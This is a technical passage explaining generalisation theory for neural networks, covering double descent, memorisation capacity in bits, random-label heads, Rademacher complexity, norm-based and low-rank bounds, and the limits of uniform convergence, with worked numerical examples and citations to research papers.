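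To predict where the peak occurs, Nakkiran and colleagues defined effective model complexity as the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. They conjectured that the peak occurs when this number is close to the size of the training set. The VC dimension and Rademacher complexity can't be used to predict the peak's location, because adding label noise or training for longer moves the peak without changing either measure. The conjecture is vague because it doesn't specify how close the two numbers must be.

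### The peak in linear regression

Linear regression has a similar peak, and its height can be calculated. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, consider an outcome that depends on 100 independent features plus noise. A statistician has 40 observations and fits a regression on p randomly chosen features. If p is more than 40, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, and the statistician uses the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, called the minimum-norm solution.

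Suppose the features together contribute a variance of 1 to the outcome and the noise contributes 0.04. For p up to 38, the expected squared error on new data is

(1 − p/100 + 0.04) × (1 + p/(39 − p))

The first bracket is the variance that the fitted features cannot explain, which comes from the noise and from the features left out. The second is the factor by which fitting amplifies it. For p of 42 or more, the error is

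(p/100) × (1 − 40/p) + (1 − p/100 + 0.04) × (1 + 40/(p − 41))

The new term at the front arises because 40 observations give information about only 40 directions in the space of coefficients. The minimum-norm solution is zero in all the others, so it misses part of the signal. The formulas give these errors:

| Features fitted | 0 | 20 | 38 | 39 to 41 | 42 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
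| Expected squared error | 1.04 | 1.72 | 25.7 | infinite | 25.4 | 1.57 | 0.67 |

At 40 features, only one set of coefficients fits the data exactly. It has to reproduce the noise as well as the signal, which can require very large coefficients for combinations of features that hardly vary in the sample. With more features, the same fit is possible with smaller coefficients. For example, if one observation has the outcome 1 and every feature equals 1, a single coefficient must be 1, but four coefficients can be ¼ each, which reduces the sum of the squared coefficients from 1 to ¼.

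The statistician chose the minimum-norm solution deliberately, but ordinary training can reach it without anyone choosing it. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) explains that gradient descent on a linear model reaches this solution when it starts from zero. The same explanation may apply to some very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models because their weights barely change during training. It is less clear how well it applies to other networks.

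Even in linear regression, using every feature isn't always best. If the features' importance falls off quickly and the statistician knows their order, adapting the first formula gives an error of about 0.12 for the 14 most important features, far below the 0.67 for all 100. Hastie and colleagues show that a well-chosen penalty on large coefficients beats the minimum-norm solution at every model size when the features are independent and equally variable. Such a penalty also removes the peak. But when a few underlying factors drive both the features and the outcome, the best choice can be a very large model with no penalty.

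A small norm is not a reliable sign of low error either. Zhang and colleagues fitted handwritten digits with a minimum-norm method and got a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images halved the error to 0.6% but raised the norm from about 220 to 390.

### Measuring memorisation in bits

Counting examples is a crude way to measure memorisation, because one example may contain much more information than another. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured it in bits instead. They trained small GPT-style language models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so each string carries 704. Since the strings have no patterns to learn, a model can encode one in fewer than 704 bits only by memorising some of it. If it can encode a training string in 100 bits, it has memorised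 604 bits of that string.

As the training set grew, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used for memorisation. These figures are lower bounds on how much the models can memorise, because training may not find the best weights.

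Later measurements suggest the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter depends heavily on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the experiment with another family of transformers and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2.00 for an adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to an existing language model. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had earlier also estimated about 2 bits, but for invented facts, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares their estimate with the figure of 3.6. In several of these studies, though, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

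Random labels for the example network's 50,000 images contain about 166,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per weight, the network could memorise about 22 times as much, and even at 0.78 bits per weight it could memorise more than the labels contain. Image classifiers may differ from language models, but these figures make it less surprising that networks of this size can fit random labels.

With real text, Morris and colleagues found that test loss peaked when the information in the training set was about equal to the model's capacity, and fell once the data exceeded it, possibly because a model that can no longer memorise each example separately has to rely on patterns the examples share. Large language models are usually far past this point. For example, Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise about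 3.6 gigabytes, or about 1/2,000 of that text. Even if the text could be compressed tenfold, most of it would not fit. The puzzle of networks that memorise everything and still predict well therefore applies more to image classifiers trained repeatedly on small data sets than to such language models.

### Does suppressing memorisation help?

A network's ability to memorise random labels does not show how much it memorises when it trains on real ones. Becker and Risse (2024), in *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric*, tested this by giving every CIFAR-100 image a random label as well as its real one. The network trained on the real labels, while small extra output layers, called heads, tried to predict the random labels from its internal features. Since the heads did not influence the rest of the network, they could succeed only if the features already identified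 individual images. Their accuracy approached 100% and kept rising after the network had fitted the real labels.

Becker and Risse then added a penalty on features that revealed the random labels. This reduced memorisation but did not improve test accuracy.

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the method to ImageNet with a vision transformer. A single-layer head predicted about 70% of the random labels. Adding a penalty to suppress memorisation raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points to 68.5%. The same penalty gave no improvement when the random labels changed after every pass through the data, so that there was nothing to memorise. But on CIFAR-100, suppressing memorisation lowered test accuracy for both a vision transformer and a convolutional network.

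Becker and colleagues suggest that memorisation helps when the training set has too few examples of some kinds of image. A new image may then resemble one memorised example more than it fits any general pattern the network has learned. In support of this, the penalty improved test accuracy on ImageNet only when they trained on a large part of the data. On a version of ImageNet with very few examples of some classes, the penalty left the network unable to recognise those classes. The penalty helped substantially when some labels were wrong, as expected, since memorising a wrong label cannot improve predictions.

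It is less clear how much memorisation the penalty removed. When Becker and colleagues applied it to the last of the transformer's 12 layers, random labels became easier to predict from layers 2 to 6. Applying it to every layer prevented this shift, but then test accuracy did not improve.

### What transfers to trained networks

Parameters are easy to count, but the count no longer ranks networks correctly once they can fit the training data, because adding parameters can then lower the test error. Effective model complexity needs few assumptions and helps locate the peak in test error, but measuring it requires training the network repeatedly on samples of different sizes. It would also make a poor penalty in model selection, because Nakkiran and colleagues expect increasing it to lower the test error on both sides of the peak.

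Memorisation capacity in bits is more practical for language models. Once someone has measured the bits per parameter for an architecture and training method, others can multiply that figure by the number of parameters to estimate whether a training set is small enough to memorise. The estimate does not bound the error.

Measuring the accuracy of a random-label head takes little compute, and unlike the VC dimension, this accuracy can differ between two trained networks with the same architecture. The head tests only the features of one trained network, whereas Rademacher complexity depends on the best fit by any function in the class. The accuracy therefore can't replace Rademacher complexity in a guarantee, although Becker and colleagues treat it as an estimate of that complexity. Lower random-label accuracy went with better predictions on ImageNet but worse ones on CIFAR-100, so it also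 can't be used to rank networks in general.

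## Rademacher complexity, weight norms and margins

Rademacher complexity turns the random-label experiment into a definition. Toss a fair coin for each of the n training inputs to give it a sign σ of +1 or −1. Then find the function in the hypothesis class whose outputs agree best with the signs. The empirical Rademacher complexity is the average of this best agreement over all the ways the coins can fall:

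Rad(F) = (1/n) × E[ max over f in F of (σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ)) ]

A class with only one function has a complexity of zero, because the random signs cancel on average. With two inputs, a class made up of the constant functions +1 and −1 has a complexity of ½. When the two random signs agree, one of the functions matches them perfectly, and when they differ, both functions have zero correlation with them. A class that can produce all four patterns of signs on the two inputs has a complexity of 1. With 50,000 inputs, the two constant functions have a complexity of only about 0.004.

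Unlike the VC dimension, Rademacher complexity depends on the actual inputs and on the size of the outputs, so limiting a network's weights can reduce it.

### From random signs to a bound on the gap

For losses between 0 and 1, the following bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every function in the class at once:

true loss − training loss ≤ 2 Rad(losses) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

Lei and Xie (2026) use this form in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*. Rad(losses) is the complexity of the functions that give the loss on each example. With 50,000 examples and δ = 5%, the last term is 0.018, so the bound depends almost entirely on the complexity.

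The proof, called symmetrisation, begins like Vapnik and Chervonenkis's, with an imaginary second sample. A function's true loss is its expected average loss on that sample, so the largest gap in the class is, on average, no more than the largest difference between the average losses on the two samples. As in the earlier proof, randomly swapping paired examples between the samples does not change the expected value of this largest difference. Each swap reverses the sign of one pair's contribution, so we can multiply every contribution by a random sign. The maximum of the resulting sum is at most the sum of two maxima, one for each sample, and each of these is on average the Rademacher complexity, which gives the factor of 2.

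Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted labellings at this point, whereas the newer proof uses the best correlation directly. The last term in the bound accounts for the chance that the training set is unusual. Replacing one example changes the largest gap by at most 1/n, so it is rarely far from its average.

For a two-class network that outputs +1 or −1, the complexity of the errors is half that of the outputs, so the bound on the gap becomes Rad(F) + 0.018. A network that gets 99% of random signs right has a correlation of 0.98 with them. Zhang and colleagues' image classifiers fitted more than 99% of their random labels, so a similar two-class network would have a complexity close to 1, which makes the bound vacuous. With real-valued outputs and no limit on the weights, the complexity is infinite, because multiplying the last layer by ten multiplies every correlation by ten.

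### Linear predictors with small weights

The effect of limiting the weights is easiest to see in linear predictors, which output w·x, the weighted sum of the input values. Suppose that the weight vector w has length at most B and every input has length at most R. For given signs, the best w points in the same direction as the signed sum of the inputs, σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ, and the agreement is B times the length of that sum. In the squared length, the products of different inputs have random signs and average to zero. Only the n squared lengths of the inputs remain, so the average length of the sum is at most R√n. Dividing by n gives

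Rad(F) ≤ BR/√n

The bound does not depend on the number of values in each input. With B = 10, R = 1 and 50,000 images, the complexity is at most 0.045, whether an image has 3,000 pixels or 3 million. The VC dimension of linear classifiers, by contrast, rises with every additional input value. If all the inputs have length R, the bound is at most √2 times the actual complexity, by an inequality that Lei and Xie use.

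Linear predictors can still fit random signs if their weights are large enough. Suppose the 50,000 inputs have length 1 and are all perpendicular to one another. If w is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its random sign, it reproduces the signs exactly and has length √50,000, or about 224. At B = 224 the bound reaches 1, as it should for a class that can fit any signs. Limiting the length of w to 10 excludes such solutions without reducing the number of parameters.

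### Margins and fat-shattering

Bounding the error rate requires turning scores into right and wrong answers, and a score of 0.01 gives the same label as a score of 100. The usual solution is to count a training example as fully correct only if its margin is at least some value γ. The margin is the score for the right class minus the highest score for any other class. In a two-class model with a single output, it is the output multiplied by the label, which is +1 or −1.

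The ramp loss is 1 for a wrong answer, falls in a straight line as the margin rises from 0 to γ, and is 0 above that. Its slope is never steeper than 1/γ, and passing a class of functions through a curve of limited slope multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most that slope. For linear predictors and the same 50,000 examples, this gives

true error ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + 2BR/(γ√n) + 0.018

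With B = 10, R = 1 and γ = 1, the middle term is 0.089. If 3% of the training examples have a margin below 1, the true error is at most about 14%.

Multiplying all the weights by ten multiplies both B and the margins by ten, so the bound is unchanged if γ also grows tenfold. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that this normalisation is necessary. A bound that used margins but ignored the weights would be invalid, because rescaling the weights can make the margins as large as we like without changing any prediction.

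Peter Bartlett had applied similar reasoning to neural networks in 1998, using the fat-shattering dimension. At scale γ, this is the largest number of inputs, each with its own threshold, for which the functions can produce every pattern of outputs at least γ above or below the thresholds. The pseudo-dimension is defined the same way, except that the outputs can be above or below the thresholds by any amount. For linear predictors, the fat-shattering dimension is at most (BR/γ)², which is 100 in the example above.

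Bartlett studied networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, whose output follows a bounded S-shaped curve. If the absolute values of the weights into each unit add up to at most A, the true error exceeds a measure of the training error by at most about A³√(ln D/n), ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors. Here D is the number of input values and n is the number of training examples. The bound depends on the size of the weights but not on the number of hidden units. For 50,000 colour images with 3,072 values each, the expression is 0.10 if A is 2 and 12.7 if A is 10.

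### The spectral-norm bound

The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. A ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so a deep ReLU network can amplify a change in its input by at most the product of its layers' spectral norms. This product is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the greatest change in output per unit change in input.

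Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a margin bound based on this product. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the true error exceeds the share of training examples with margin below γ by at most about

R × P × C / (γ√n)

Here P is the product of the spectral norms, and C is a correction for how far the weights are from reference matrices chosen before training. To calculate C, first take the change in each unit's incoming weights relative to the reference, measure its length, and add up these lengths over all the units in a layer. Divide the total by the layer's spectral norm and call the result c. With L layers,

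C = (c₁^(2/3) + … + c_L^(2/3))^(3/2)

The reference matrices can be zero or the initial weights. For a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, the identity matrix is a natural choice. The bound holds for all networks and margins at once, so we can calculate it from the weights after training.

The proof replaces the infinite class of networks with a finite list, called a cover. Every network in the class has nearly the same outputs on the training set as some network on the list. For a single layer, any weight matrix of bounded norm is an average of very simple matrices, and the average of a few random draws from these approximates it well. This limits how many matrices that layer's cover needs.

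Bartlett and colleagues then work through the layers in order. Approximating a layer introduces an error, which the later layers can enlarge by at most the product of their spectral norms. The length of the full list is the product of the lengths for the individual layers, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. The powers of 2/3 and 3/2 in C come from dividing the permitted error among the layers so that the bound on this sum is as small as possible. Dudley's integral, a standard tool, then combines covers of different precision into a bound on the Rademacher complexity.

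### What the product does in a ten-layer network

The product of spectral norms grows exponentially with depth whenever the typical norm is above 1:

| Spectral norm of each layer | 2 layers | 10 layers | 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| 2.83 | 8 | 32,768 | 1.07 billion |

The value of 2.83 is typical of untrained ReLU networks. A common initialisation method draws random weights just large enough for a typical signal to keep its length from layer to layer. A large square matrix of such weights has a spectral norm of about 2√2, or 2.83, because it stretches some directions much more than the typical one. After ten layers, a typical signal therefore has about the same length as at the start, while the product of the spectral norms is 32,768.

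If the example network has layers of equal width, each has about 316 units. With this initialisation and reference matrices of zero, c is about 158 for each layer and C is about 5,000. For images of length 1 and a margin of 1, the bound is about 730,000. Using the initial weights as the reference matrices makes the bound much smaller if training changes the weights only slightly. If each unit's incoming weights change by 1% of their length, C falls to 50, but the bound is still about 7,300.

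Bartlett and colleagues used the bound to make comparisons rather than to certify an error rate. They trained a version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 without regularisation, using either true or random labels. The product of spectral norms rose and fell with the gap between test and training error, but the sum of squared weights did not. The product kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed this growth. The raw margins were similar for true and random labels, but once divided by the full spectral complexity (P times C) and the size of the inputs, they were clearly smaller for random labels.

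This measure distinguishes true labels from random ones, which the VC dimension cannot do, but it is less reliable across data sets. The normalised margins for CIFAR-100 with its true labels were about as small as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues consider this consistent with the high test error on CIFAR-100, but a network trained on true labels still predicts far better than chance. Weight decay had no visible effect on the normalised margins. Later comparisons of many networks found that measures based on spectral norms could rank them in the wrong order.

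### Removing the explicit dependence on depth

Another proof technique, called peeling, removes one layer at a time from the Rademacher complexity. It usually measures a layer by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. In a 2015 bound by Behnam Neyshabur, Ryota Tomioka and Nathan Srebro, each removal also multiplied the bound by 2, for a total factor of 1,024 with ten layers. Noah Golowich, Alexander Rakhlin and Ohad Shamir reduced the total factor in 2018 to roughly the square root of the depth, about 3.2 for ten layers. They peeled the layers inside an exponential function and took a logarithm at the end, which turns a product of ten 2s into a sum of ten equal terms.

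The product of the norms remained, and Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) show in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* that it can be large even when no layer lengthens any vector. If each matrix has r singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to zero, its Frobenius norm is √r, and the number of examples the bound requires grows like r to the power of the depth. For the example network with its usual initialisation, each Frobenius norm is about 25, and the product over ten layers is about 10¹⁴.

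A better proof cannot remove the product of layer norms from the bound without changing the class of networks. Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, measure each layer by the largest sum of absolute weights into any one unit, and limit the product of these norms to K. For ten layers without bias terms and 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, all between −1 and 1, their upper bound on the Rademacher complexity is about 0.027K. For ReLU networks, they also prove a lower bound proportional to K. The proof uses the fact that every such class contains a simple network that multiplies a single input value by K/2.

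The spectral product assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, which may not be true of a trained network. In one version of their bound, Ledent and colleagues address this by replacing the product of the norms up to each layer with the largest signal that reaches that layer on the training data. They note that this signal is often much smaller than the product it replaces, though the product of the later layers' norms remains in the bound.

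### Bounds based on distance from initialisation

Training often moves the weights much less than their total size, so several bounds measure distance from the starting point. Sanjeev Arora, Simon Du and colleagues calculated in 2019 how far a very wide two-layer ReLU network has to move to fit a given set of labels. They used a table H with one entry for each pair of training images. For images of length 1, the entry is the inner product of the two images multiplied by the probability that a random hidden unit is active for both. With y for the list of labels, +1 or −1, the main term of their bound on the true error is

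√(2 yᵀH⁻¹y / n)

The quantity yᵀH⁻¹y is roughly the squared distance that the hidden weights travel. For example, suppose the entry in H for two similar images is 0.4. Each image's entry with itself is always 0.5. If the two images have the same label, yᵀH⁻¹y is 2.2. If they have opposite labels, it is 20, because the weights must move much further to separate them.

Random labels assign different classes to many similar images. Because the diagonal entries of H are ½, yᵀH⁻¹y averages at least 2n for random labels, which puts the bound at about 2 or more. This is vacuous, as a bound for random labels should be. The bound can be much smaller for true labels. The formula depends only on the images and labels, so we can evaluate it before training.

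The theorem applies only to networks far wider than those used in practice, and the required width grows as a power of the number of examples. At such widths the network behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features. Ledent and colleagues describe the assumptions behind such bounds as very strict, and cite work in which networks of this kind did no better than moderately overparameterised ones.

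Lei and Xie's bounds, published in April 2026, hold for two-layer networks of any width and any activation function of limited slope. Their main measure is a path norm. For each hidden unit, it multiplies the distance the incoming weights have moved by the absolute size of the outgoing weight, then sums these products over all the units. Earlier bounds typically multiplied one total for the hidden layer by another for the output layer. If only one of 10,000 hidden units moves and all the output weights are equal, the path norm is 100 times smaller than the product used in those earlier bounds.

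The proof treats hidden units that have moved very little separately and groups the rest by how far they have moved, with each group covering twice the distance of the one before. The resulting bound on the gap contains the path norm and a term for the outputs of the hidden units at initialisation. The width enters the path-norm term only through a logarithm.

Lei and Xie tested the bound on two-class problems, distinguishing 1s from 7s in 13,007 MNIST images and aeroplanes from cars in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The networks ranged from 64 hidden units to 262,144 for the digits and 131,072 for the photographs. The largest had more than 200 million weights, or about 20,000 per image. With all constants included, the bound on the gap stayed below 1 in every setting, and none of the earlier bounds they calculated did so.

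Staying below 1 is a lenient standard here. Guessing between two equally common classes gives an error of 50%, so a bound on the gap that lies between 0.5 and 1 doesn't show that the network beats guessing. The constants are also large. For the digits, the formula gives more than 0.1 at 95% confidence even if training leaves the hidden weights unchanged. Training stopped after at most 20 passes through the digits or 50 through the photographs, and earlier if the training error fell below 0.1, which probably helped keep the weights close to their initial values. Lei and Xie leave the extension to deeper and convolutional networks as an open problem.

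### Bounds for low-rank weights

Deep networks may also be simpler than their size suggests because their weight matrices are close to low rank. The output of a matrix of rank r varies in only r independent directions. A 316 × 316 matrix of rank r can be described with about 632r numbers instead of about 100,000. Ledent and colleagues explain why training might favour such matrices. In a network without activation functions, weight decay on each layer is equivalent to a penalty on the product of the weight matrices, and this penalty gets closer to a penalty on the product's rank as depth increases.

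Trained matrices are rarely of exactly low rank, so the proof splits each one in two. It counts the parameters of the part containing the few directions that the matrix stretches strongly, and uses the small norm of the part containing the many directions it stretches little. A number p between 0 and 2 for each layer sets the balance, and we can choose it after training. At p = 0 the bound depends only on the rank. As p rises, more of the matrix can count as small, but the product of spectral norms matters more. The number of examples needed grows with that product raised to the power 2p/(p + 2). At p = 0.5 a product of 1,024 contributes a factor of 16, compared with about a million in the 2017 spectral bound, where the product is squared.

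For matrices of exactly low rank, the bound on the gap is about √(L × S/n), again ignoring constants and logarithms. Here L is the number of layers, and S is the sum over layers of the rank times the combined input and output widths. For the example network, the bound is 3.6 if every matrix has rank 10, and still 1.1 if every matrix has rank 1. With rank 1, each layer can pass on only a single number, which would make the network useless for sorting images into ten classes. The bound therefore gives no useful guarantee for a network of this size.

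The experiments therefore compare how the bounds grow with width. Ledent and colleagues encouraged low rank by placing four linear layers before each non-linear hidden layer and by using the strongest weight decay that still gave at least 90% accuracy on MNIST. As the width rose from 300 to 700, the generalisation gap hardly changed, and their bound grew more slowly than the others. Their bound also grew the slowest on CIFAR-10, where they held the spectral norms at 1. In those experiments, the best value of p for the convolutional layers was often zero, so the norms of those layers contributed nothing to the bound. All these comparisons leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

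Andrea Pinto, Akshay Rangamani and Tomaso Poggio independently published another low-rank bound in 2025, which contains a constant raised to the power of the depth. Ledent and colleagues estimate that the constant is at least 11, which would mean a factor of about 26 billion for ten layers. Pinto and colleagues conjecture that a more careful proof could remove it. Ledent and colleagues acknowledge that their own bounds are vacuous for large networks unless someone optimises the bounds aggressively. They also note that most research on low rank in trained networks concerns the signals passing between layers, while their theorem requires the weights to have low rank.

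### Adjusting the complexity for the optimiser

We learn little from these restrictions about how training chooses a function. In *Learning in the Right Directions*, Rana, Das and colleagues (2026) use random signs to study the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. A gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training estimates it from a small batch of examples. Rana and colleagues fix the weights at one moment and consider every update that the optimiser might make from a plausible batch. They take the difference between each example's gradient and the average gradient, give these differences random signs, average them over a batch, and find the possible update that correlates best with the result. The expected size of this correlation is the algorithmically adjusted directional Rademacher complexity.

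The same symmetrisation argument shows that the slope of the loss along any possible update, when estimated from the batch, is off by at most twice this complexity plus a term for unlucky batches. If the curvature of the loss is also bounded, this guarantees a minimum decrease in the loss from one step.

This guarantee does not bound the generalisation gap. It applies to the true loss only if every batch consists of new examples. When training reuses a fixed data set, as it usually does for image classifiers, the guarantee applies to the training loss, and a network memorising random labels could satisfy it at every step. The curvature condition can also fail for ReLU networks, because their gradients can jump when a unit switches on or off.

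The raw values are also hard to compare between optimisers, because doubling every update and halving the step size leaves training unchanged but doubles the complexity. Rana and colleagues therefore also calculate the guaranteed decrease in loss per example, which does not depend on such rescaling.

In a non-linear regression problem where the complexity could be calculated exactly, lower values went with lower expected loss. A second experiment used the complexity to choose between the updates of two common optimisers, SGD and Adam. When the language model Llama-3.3-70B was fine-tuned with a small adapter, this method reached a lower loss after 100 updates than either optimiser alone. This is evidence that the complexity can help choose updates, but not that it can guarantee a bound on the error on new data.

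A more direct way to include the training algorithm is to calculate the Rademacher complexity of only the functions that the algorithm might return. Rana and colleagues cite 2023 work by Sachs and colleagues that takes this approach and does bound the generalisation gap.

### What transfers to trained networks

The basic Rademacher bound applies to neural networks because it assumes only independent examples and a bounded loss. The spectral and low-rank bounds also hold for ordinary deep ReLU networks, although the low-rank bound improves on counting parameters only if the weight matrices are close to low rank. The bounds near initialisation apply less widely because they cover only two-layer networks, and the 2019 version also requires those networks to be extremely wide.

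The exact Rademacher complexity of a network class is impractical to compute. Training on a few random sign patterns estimates a lower bound, which can show that a generalization bound is vacuous but not that the complexity is small. Weight norms are much easier to compute, and the spectral norm of an ordinary layer takes little time even when the matrix is large.

For deep networks like the example, the resulting guarantees are uninformative. Lei and Xie's results show that a two-layer network can have a bound below 1 despite having thousands of weights per image, but that bound may still be no lower than the error rate of guessing. Normalised margins rank networks better than the VC dimension does because they depend on the labels and the learned weights. They distinguished networks trained on true labels from networks trained on random labels for the same images, but those networks differ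 far more than the ones people normally choose between.

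## Whether a bound over a whole class can explain generalisation

Norm-based bounds exclude networks with large weights, but they must hold for every network that remains. The class can be shrunk further, to only the functions that training produces. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) proved that for some models even this smallest class gives a nearly vacuous bound.

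### The smallest possible class

Uniform convergence means that training error and true error are close for every function in a class at once. For a class H, the uniform convergence bound is the smallest ε for which, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set S,

max over h in H of |true error of h − error of h on S| ≤ ε

VC and Rademacher guarantees are upper limits on this quantity.

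Nagarajan and Kolter define the tightest algorithm-dependent form of a uniform convergence bound. It uses a collection of typical training sets with a total probability of at least 1 − δ, and considers only the functions that the training algorithm returns on those sets. The bound is the largest difference between a function's true error and its error on a training set, over every pairing of these functions and training sets. The collection is chosen to make this difference as small as possible. The class of functions cannot be reduced further without leaving out some that training returns.

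The pairs include functions matched with training sets they were not learned from. A function's error on every typical sample, not only the one it was learned from, must therefore be close to its true error.

### A classifier that fails on a mirrored training set

The simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal values and D noise values. The signal depends only on the label, and the noise is Gaussian and unrelated to the label. The squared length of the noise is about 32. Training starts from zero and takes one gradient step per example, so the final weights are the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1.

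Suppose that D is 1,000 times the number of training examples. The scores below are multiplied by the correct label, so a positive total means a correct answer:

| Example | Signal | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| New example | 4 | typically between −1 and 1 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The weights include each training example's own noise, which adds 32 to that example's score. The noise in a new example is almost unrelated to the weights, so the signal determines the answer and the classifier gets only about 1 new example in 26,000 wrong. But if we reverse the noise in every training example, the classifier gets all of them wrong.

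The proof uses this mirrored training set as its "bad" data set. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the mirrored set is exactly as likely as the original. If δ is ¼, the training sets outside the collection have a total probability of at most ¼. The same limit applies to the sets whose mirror images are outside it, so with probability at least ½, a training set and its mirror image are both in the collection. A classifier learned from such a training set has a true error of at most some tiny ε, but its error on the mirrored set is 1. Any two-sided uniform convergence bound is therefore at least 1 − ε.

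The standard margin bound for linear predictors also fails here. It divides the length of the weight vector by the square root of the number of examples, but that length grows at the same rate, so the bound stays at about 1.9 however large the training set is.

Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units. The two classes lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. The test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. To build the bad data set, they moved each training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all of the moved points, although this set has the same distribution as the training set. Its decision boundary bulged far enough around each training point to take in the moved point, but elsewhere it usually ran between the spheres.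 This part of the argument relies on an experiment because nobody had a formula for the trained network.

They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny fluctuations near the training data. The fluctuations rarely affect new examples, but they prevent uniform convergence from giving a useful bound. The evidence comes from artificial data with a known symmetry, which makes it possible to build a mirrored data set, and there is no obvious way to do the same with photographs.

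### Bounds that grow with the training set

The measurements on real images are less direct. Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST digits, updating the weights after each example. They stopped when 99% of training examples had a margin of at least 10. With n training examples, the test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43). The distance from initialisation grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n.

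The 2017 spectral bound and a related bound by Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least as fast as n^0.68, where n is the number of training examples. With 16 times as much data, the test error falls to less than a third of its earlier value, while the bounds become more than six times as large. By contrast, a bound based on the parameter count falls as the amount of data increases. The norm-based bounds behaved better with larger batches, so their growth depends partly on how the network is trained.

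### Two-sided and one-sided bounds

The mirrored set is an unlucky sample on which a good classifier does badly. This failure is harmless because a guarantee of low error only has to rule out the opposite, a bad classifier that does well on its training set. Bartlett and Long (2020) make this objection in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*. Nagarajan and Kolter had acknowledged that their theorem does not cover one-sided bounds, but they pointed out that existing proofs limit the gap in both directions and showed that this applies even to PAC-Bayes bounds, which people usually state as one-sided.

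If the algorithm works on a single known distribution, the class of all functions with low true error trivially gives a one-sided bound. This explains nothing, because defining the class requires knowing which functions predict well. Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, therefore require a bound to hold for a family of distributions. Their linear problem resembles the one above, except that the signal can lie in any direction, and the class must contain the typical results of training for every direction. They prove that one-sided bounds then also fail for a certain range of signal strengths.

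In the same range, any classifier whose margin is close to the largest possible provably has almost no test error, both for the linear problem and for a two-layer network on a non-linear one. Yet a classifier with half the largest margin may do no better than guessing. Classical margin bounds cannot reflect such a sharp change, because halving the margin multiplies them by only a fixed factor. A bound large enough to hold for the bad classifier must therefore also be fairly large for the good one.

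### Applying uniform convergence to a surrogate

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply the technique to a simpler predictor that stands in for the learned one. With h for the learned function and Q for this surrogate, the generalisation gap of h is the sum of

- the true error of h minus the true error of Q,
- the true error of Q minus its training error,
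- the training error of Q minus the training error of h.

Only the middle difference requires uniform convergence. A surrogate with less memorised detail usually has a higher training error but a smaller gap.

One of their examples is a classifier of bit strings that makes mistakes only on the opposites of its training examples, with every 0 and 1 swapped. These opposites form a bad data set, so uniform convergence fails for the classifier itself. The surrogate is what training would return, on average, if the first k bits of every training example were random. For 50,000 examples of 100 bits each and k = 30, their formula bounds the original classifier's expected gap by about 0.0007.

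For linear regression, their surrogate is the minimum-norm fit to the training data with the noise removed from the outcomes. Nobody has such data, so the surrogate exists only in the proof. The proof also needs other methods to show that the surrogate and the learned function have similar true errors. For a deep network, the hard part is finding a surrogate for which this can be shown. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that earlier bounds for compressed or randomised networks may have succeeded because compression and randomisation suppress the memorised detail.

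### Considering only functions that interpolate

Another repair keeps the learned function but restricts the class to functions that fit the training data perfectly. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) studies linear regression with a few useful features and a huge number of very weak "junk" features. The minimum-norm solution uses the junk features to fit the noise in the training outcomes. On a new input, the junk features' contributions nearly cancel, so the true error approaches the noise variance σ², the lowest possible.

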